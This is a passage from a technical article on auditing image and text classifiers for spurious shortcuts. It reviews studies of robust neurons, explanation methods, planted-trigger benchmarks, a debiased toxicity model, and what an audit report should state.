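| The model under audit also assigns photographs of the pattern alone to the class | The feature is harmful |
| People label none of the inspected neurons as spurious | Those few neurons probably detect no spurious pattern |

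The second and third results are much more convincing with a control. Wong and colleagues used one when they studied the mistakes of an ImageNet classifier with a sparse head. In over 30% of its misclassifications, setting a single neuron to zero corrected the prediction. Annotators who didn't know the true or predicted class looked at misclassified images next to a picture of what the top neuron for the predicted class responds to. They found that pattern in 70.7% of the images, compared with 16.6% when the pattern came from a randomly chosen neuron. An auditor who uses a separate reference model can't switch off its neurons inside the classifier being audited, so the control has to come from changing or comparing photographs.

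### Why an empty list is weak evidence

In the first Salient ImageNet study, 139 of the 232 classes had no spurious feature among their top five neurons, but a rough calculation suggests that 23% of those 139, or about 32 classes, have one among the next five. The calculation assumes that ranks six to ten have the same average rate of spurious features as ranks one to five, which was 13.8%. It uses a beta-binomial model, which lets the rate vary between classes. An equal rate in all classes would give 52% instead of 23%, but spurious features cluster in certain classes, since 60% of classes had none and random scatter would give 48%. For a class with no spurious feature among its top ten neurons, the same model gives a 16% chance of one among the next five. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, which suggests that the true figures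 are higher, though labelling errors could move them either way.

The comparison between the neuron labels and Spurious ImageNet points in the same direction. The labels flagged 54 of its 100 classes, which implied that about 66% of all ImageNet classes have a spurious feature. If an audit catches 54% of affected classes and raises no false alarms, the probability that a class with an empty list is affected is

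$$\frac{0.66 \times 0.46}{0.66 \times 0.46 + 0.34} \approx 0.47$$

The empty list has lowered the probability only from 66% to 47%.

A short list of neurons can be even less informative for language models. Wong and colleagues studied a film review classifier that was 91.5% accurate with its ordinary dense head. With only the five most heavily weighted neurons, its accuracy fell to 53.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those five, it was still 91.3%, so someone who inspected only the top five would have studied neurons whose removal barely changed the classifier's accuracy.

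### Explanations and unknown shortcuts

To measure how often a method finds a shortcut, researchers need models whose shortcuts they know. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained such models by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The datasets were hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

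They then checked whether each model had learned the shortcut. They added the signal to images that the model did not assign to the affected class and counted how many switched to that class. They classified a model as spurious if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal.

The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. Attribution methods produce heatmaps of important pixels. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images that most affect a prediction. When the researchers knew the signal and tested for it directly, heatmaps and TCAV could reveal the tag and the stripes, but they were less effective at revealing the blur. When the researchers examined only images without the signal, none of the methods reliably showed that anything was wrong.

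The heatmaps also often marked the tag in models that did not use it, so a red area on a suspicious object does not show that the classifier relies on that object.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants knew that the classifier might use spurious signals. The table shows median ratings.

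| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (heatmaps) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

When people had no warning, heatmaps and TCAV made them slightly less favourable to the spurious model, but only moved them to the neutral midpoint of the scale. Only the group given both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the model.

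These results don't carry over directly to an audit with robust neurons. Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations only on models without adversarial training, and they suggest that this may account for some of their poor results. Their hardest condition also hides every image that contains the signal, which makes it harder than an ordinary audit. If a highly ranked neuron detected the tag, an auditor with access to the training set would see the tag in the photographs that activate the neuron most. The auditor would probably still miss the blur.

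*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective even when the user doesn't know the spurious signal.

### Whether a model's explanations look abnormal

Explanations differ even between two normal models, so a difference between a spurious model and a normal one means little without a baseline. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) trained 12 normal ResNet-50s as a baseline, varying only the random seed. They counted a method as detecting an abnormal model if that model's explanations on 50 images differed from the normal models' explanations by more, on average, than any normal model's did.

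Four of the 24 abnormal models had a planted spurious cue. The number of the correct class appeared in the bottom right corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training images, depending on the model. The last column below shows how well each method picked out the images on which a model behaved abnormally, such as those with the number. Chance is 50%.

| Method | Spurious models detected | Picking out the affected images |
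|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4 of 4 | 42–85% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 of 4 | 69–80% |
| GradCAM | 1 of 4 | 53–55% |
| Guided GradCAM | 1 of 4 | 51–70% |
| Caricatures (synthetic images of what a layer detects) | 1 of 4 | 39–77%, depending on the layer |

GradCAM is the most relevant method here because Neuhaus and colleagues use it for the heatmaps of their neural PCA components. It performed close to chance at picking out the affected images. However, a program compared the explanations in this study, and a person might notice a highlighted number even if it barely changes the overall similarity of two heatmaps. Four models are also too few to rank the methods.

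Denain and Steinhardt included adversarially trained networks as abnormal models to detect, not as tools for finding shortcuts. Most explanation methods easily detected most of these networks. A robust network's explanations therefore differ clearly from a standard network's, which is another reason to test every feature on the model under audit.

### Planted triggers

In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can identify a shortcut from synthetic images. They fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 on altered data so that 12 triggers each caused a particular wrong prediction. A small smiley emoji, for example, made the network predict "bullfrog". Four triggers were patches pasted onto the image, four were styles such as jaguar fur applied to the whole image, and four were ordinary objects such as a fork. The fork most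 resembles a natural spurious feature, because the researchers only relabeled photographs that already contained a fork.

Nine methods produced images that might reveal the triggers. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people were right 49% of the time. Showing people the images from all nine methods together worked slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method reliably revealed the styles.

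Two of the nine methods visualised neurons in the penultimate layer, and they did worse than visualising the class output directly. Casper and colleagues chose the neurons by doubling each activation in turn and keeping the ten that raised the class score most on average. Because the head is linear, doubling an activation adds exactly its current contribution to the score:

$$w_{kj}\,(2\phi_j(x)) - w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) = w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$$

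This ranking is almost the same as in Salient ImageNet, but it averages over validation images in general rather than images of the class. The validation images contained no pasted patches, so a neuron for the smiley would have had little activation to double and would have ranked low. Casper and colleagues give two other likely reasons for the failure: several neurons together may recognise a trigger, and most of the ten neurons show features unrelated to it. All three problems could also affect a robust model.

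They also tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained the patches. In the paper's final experiments, only occlusion, which covers parts of an image and measures how the output changes, consistently located the patch better than a simple edge detector.

A 2024 competition produced better results on the same network. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report that one entry set a new record for helping people identify the 12 known triggers. The network also had four secret triggers, which were all ordinary objects. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only one. Four entries found the chair, although it caused the intended error only 17.6% of the time, so even a weak shortcut can be found.

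Both entries that found all four triggers use methods that can compare the altered network with a clean one. *TextCAVs* (2024), for example, translates words into directions in a network's activations and measures how sensitive each class is to them. Words to which only the altered network is sensitive are likely triggers. For most natural shortcuts there is no clean network to compare against, because every model trained on ImageNet may have learned them. The planted triggers may also be easier to find because, as Casper and colleagues note, planting tends to create an unusually strong association.

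None of these studies used the neurons of a separate robust model to find a planted shortcut, so the detection rate of such an audit is unknown. The closest test is Wang and colleagues' work on Waterbirds, where robust neurons revealed the background that the dataset's designers had tied to each type of bird. But that test covered only one shortcut, which the researchers already knew about.

Denain and Steinhardt call such a check a counteraudit, in which someone plants faults and the auditors try to find them without knowing what they are. To run one with robust neurons, researchers would have to train the reference model, or at least its head, on the altered data, because a model trained only on clean images could not have learned to connect a smiley with bullfrogs. They could plant cues that differ in frequency, size and position, including some on the object and some with no particular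 location. The results would show which kinds of shortcut are less likely to be present when an audit lists none.

People can also manipulate visualisations to hide what a network uses, so an auditor should not rest a conclusion on pictures alone.

### What practitioners did with Barlow

Tests with planted shortcuts measure whether an audit finds them, but an audit is useful only if the people who receive it know what to do next. Singla and colleagues therefore also asked the 14 Microsoft practitioners who tested Barlow (five engineers, four researchers, three data scientists and two applied scientists) what they would do about the errors. In one-hour sessions, each imagined being on a team that was about to deploy a robust ResNet-50 and wanted to know where it failed.

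Each participant used a decision tree with two levels of tests to examine two groups of images. The first was one of five groups that the researchers had selected because crowd workers found their features easy to describe, and the second was chosen at random. Ten of the 14 participants could describe the features in both groups, and the other four could do so in only one. At least ten therefore succeeded with the random group, which is the fairer test.

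Participants most often proposed collecting more data, either to make the training images more varied or to correct a bias in them. One examined the class "tiger cat" and wanted to check whether most of the training photographs had green backgrounds and, if so, to add photographs with other backgrounds. The published results for a simpler tree support this idea. The robust model misclassified 77% of tiger cats overall and 88% of those for which a neuron for green backgrounds had a low activation. These figures imply an error rate of only about 23% for the remaining images, which make up roughly a sixth of the class.

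Others proposed changing the model, mostly by giving it more capacity. For instance, the participant who saw one feature used for both zebra patterns and spatulas suggested using more than one feature for them. In a private survey at the end, participants were generally enthusiastic, and one wanted this kind of analysis to be mandatory before deployment.

This is encouraging evidence that practitioners can use the pictures to plan actions. But all 14 worked for one company and had responded to messages on its mailing lists, and the study reports no comparison group that used ordinary error analysis. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who could describe both groups runs from about 45% to 88%. The study also didn't check whether the descriptions matched what the neurons detect, or whether the proposed actions would have reduced errors. The participants examined the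 robust model itself, so they didn't have to transfer a feature to another model.

### A shortcut that changed direction

A repair can remove the sign of a shortcut that an auditor looks for while leaving the model dependent on the same cue. For example, Wong and colleagues examined a language model that classifies toxicity. Its first version treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as evidence of toxicity. Debiased-BERT, which developers trained to stop this, treated the same words as evidence against toxicity.

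Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse head to each version and made word clouds of the words that most activated each neuron. In the first version, identity words made up 27% of the word clouds for neurons that count towards "toxic". In Debiased-BERT, they no longer appeared in those word clouds but made up 43% of the ones for neurons that count towards "non-toxic".

Adding "christianity" to toxic sentences led both the sparse head and the original dense head to classify most of them as non-toxic. The dense head classified 62.2% of the edited sentences as non-toxic, but this is an upper limit on the share of its predictions that changed. Wong and colleagues selected sentences that the sparse head had classified as toxic, and the dense head may have classified some of them as non-toxic even before the word was added.

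In the three examples that the paper prints, the scores fell slightly, from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49, which took them below the 0.5 threshold. How many predictions flip therefore depends on how many sentences start near the threshold. Adding a neutral word such as "chemistry" to the same sentences would show how much of the effect comes from identity.

An auditor who had looked only at evidence for "toxic" would have called the repair a success. The usual audit of an image classifier can miss the same problem, because it ranks neurons by their largest positive contributions to a class. After a repair, the auditor should also check whether the feature now lowers the class's score.

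### Audits without a robust image model

The approach so far depends on an adversarially trained image classifier, a fixed list of classes and heatmaps that ordinary people can judge. Work on other kinds of model replaces some or all of these.

| Model under audit | What replaces the robust neurons | What replaces the neuron's heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers of medical images and heart recordings (*Ensuring Medical AI Safety*) | The audited model's own neurons, and clusters of similar explanations | Relevance scores |
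| Chest X-ray classifier (*TextCAVs*) | Concepts described in words | A sensitivity score for each concept |
| Vision-language models (Hosseini and colleagues, SpurLens) | Cues proposed by a language model | The confidence of an object detector |
| Vision-language models (Augustin and colleagues, DASH) | A search through a large photo collection | Groups of real photographs that mislead the model |
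| Toxicity classifier (Wong and colleagues) | The model's own neurons with a sparse head | Word clouds |

In medicine, a shortcut is often a device or mark that accompanies an illness. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) looks for such shortcuts in two ways. One method, SpRAy, groups samples with similar explanations so that samples with unusual ones stand out. The other uses relevance scores, which measure how much each neuron contributes to the output, to find neurons that behave unlike the rest.

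The paper applies these methods to planted shortcuts, including a timestamp on images from inside the digestive tract and constant noise in electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. It also reports a case involving pacemakers, which are a sign of heart trouble but not the illness itself. One method revealed an outlying cluster of samples that contained pacemakers, and the other revealed neurons that responded to them.

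Crowd workers can judge whether a feeder is part of a hummingbird, but not whether a shadow on an X-ray is part of a disease. Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires expertise in the subject. Medical audits would therefore need clinicians as labellers, which would make inspecting many features expensive.

Vision-language models answer open questions, so an auditor has no fixed list of classes to check. People inspected five neurons for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes, but no one can list everything a user might ask a vision-language model. SpurLens and DASH can show that a model wrongly reports particular objects in particular scenes. If they find no such errors for an object, that result covers only the cues, photographs and wordings that the auditor tried.

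Methods that search the audited model directly avoid the mismatch between that model and a reference model, but their findings still need testing. In UNMASK, for example, some features failed the causal test.

### What an audit report should state

A reader needs to know what the auditor examined to judge an audit's result. The table lists what a report should state, using the first Salient ImageNet study as the example.

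| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference model and its training | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks with ε = 3 |
| Features inspected per class, and how the auditor chose them | The five neurons, out of 2,048, with the largest average contribution to the class score |
| Labelling rule | Spurious unless at least three of five workers choose "main object" |
| Tests run, and on which model | Noise with σ = 0.25 on each feature in 65 training images, for a standard ResNet-50 |
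| Features left unexamined | The other 2,043 neurons for each class, and signals without a location, such as gender |

The report should give the test results for every labelled feature, including those the audited model turned out not to use. It should also include the control and the number of images, and list features with close votes separately.

The auditor can measure how much the reference model relies on unexamined features by running it with only the inspected neurons and reporting how much accuracy remains. For example, Wong and colleagues tested a robust ResNet-50 with a dense head, and it lost more than half of its accuracy when limited to ten neurons per class. If an audit finds no spurious features but the accuracy drop is this large, most of what the model uses is still unexamined. The report should then say that people found no spurious features among the inspected neurons,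 not that the classifier has none.
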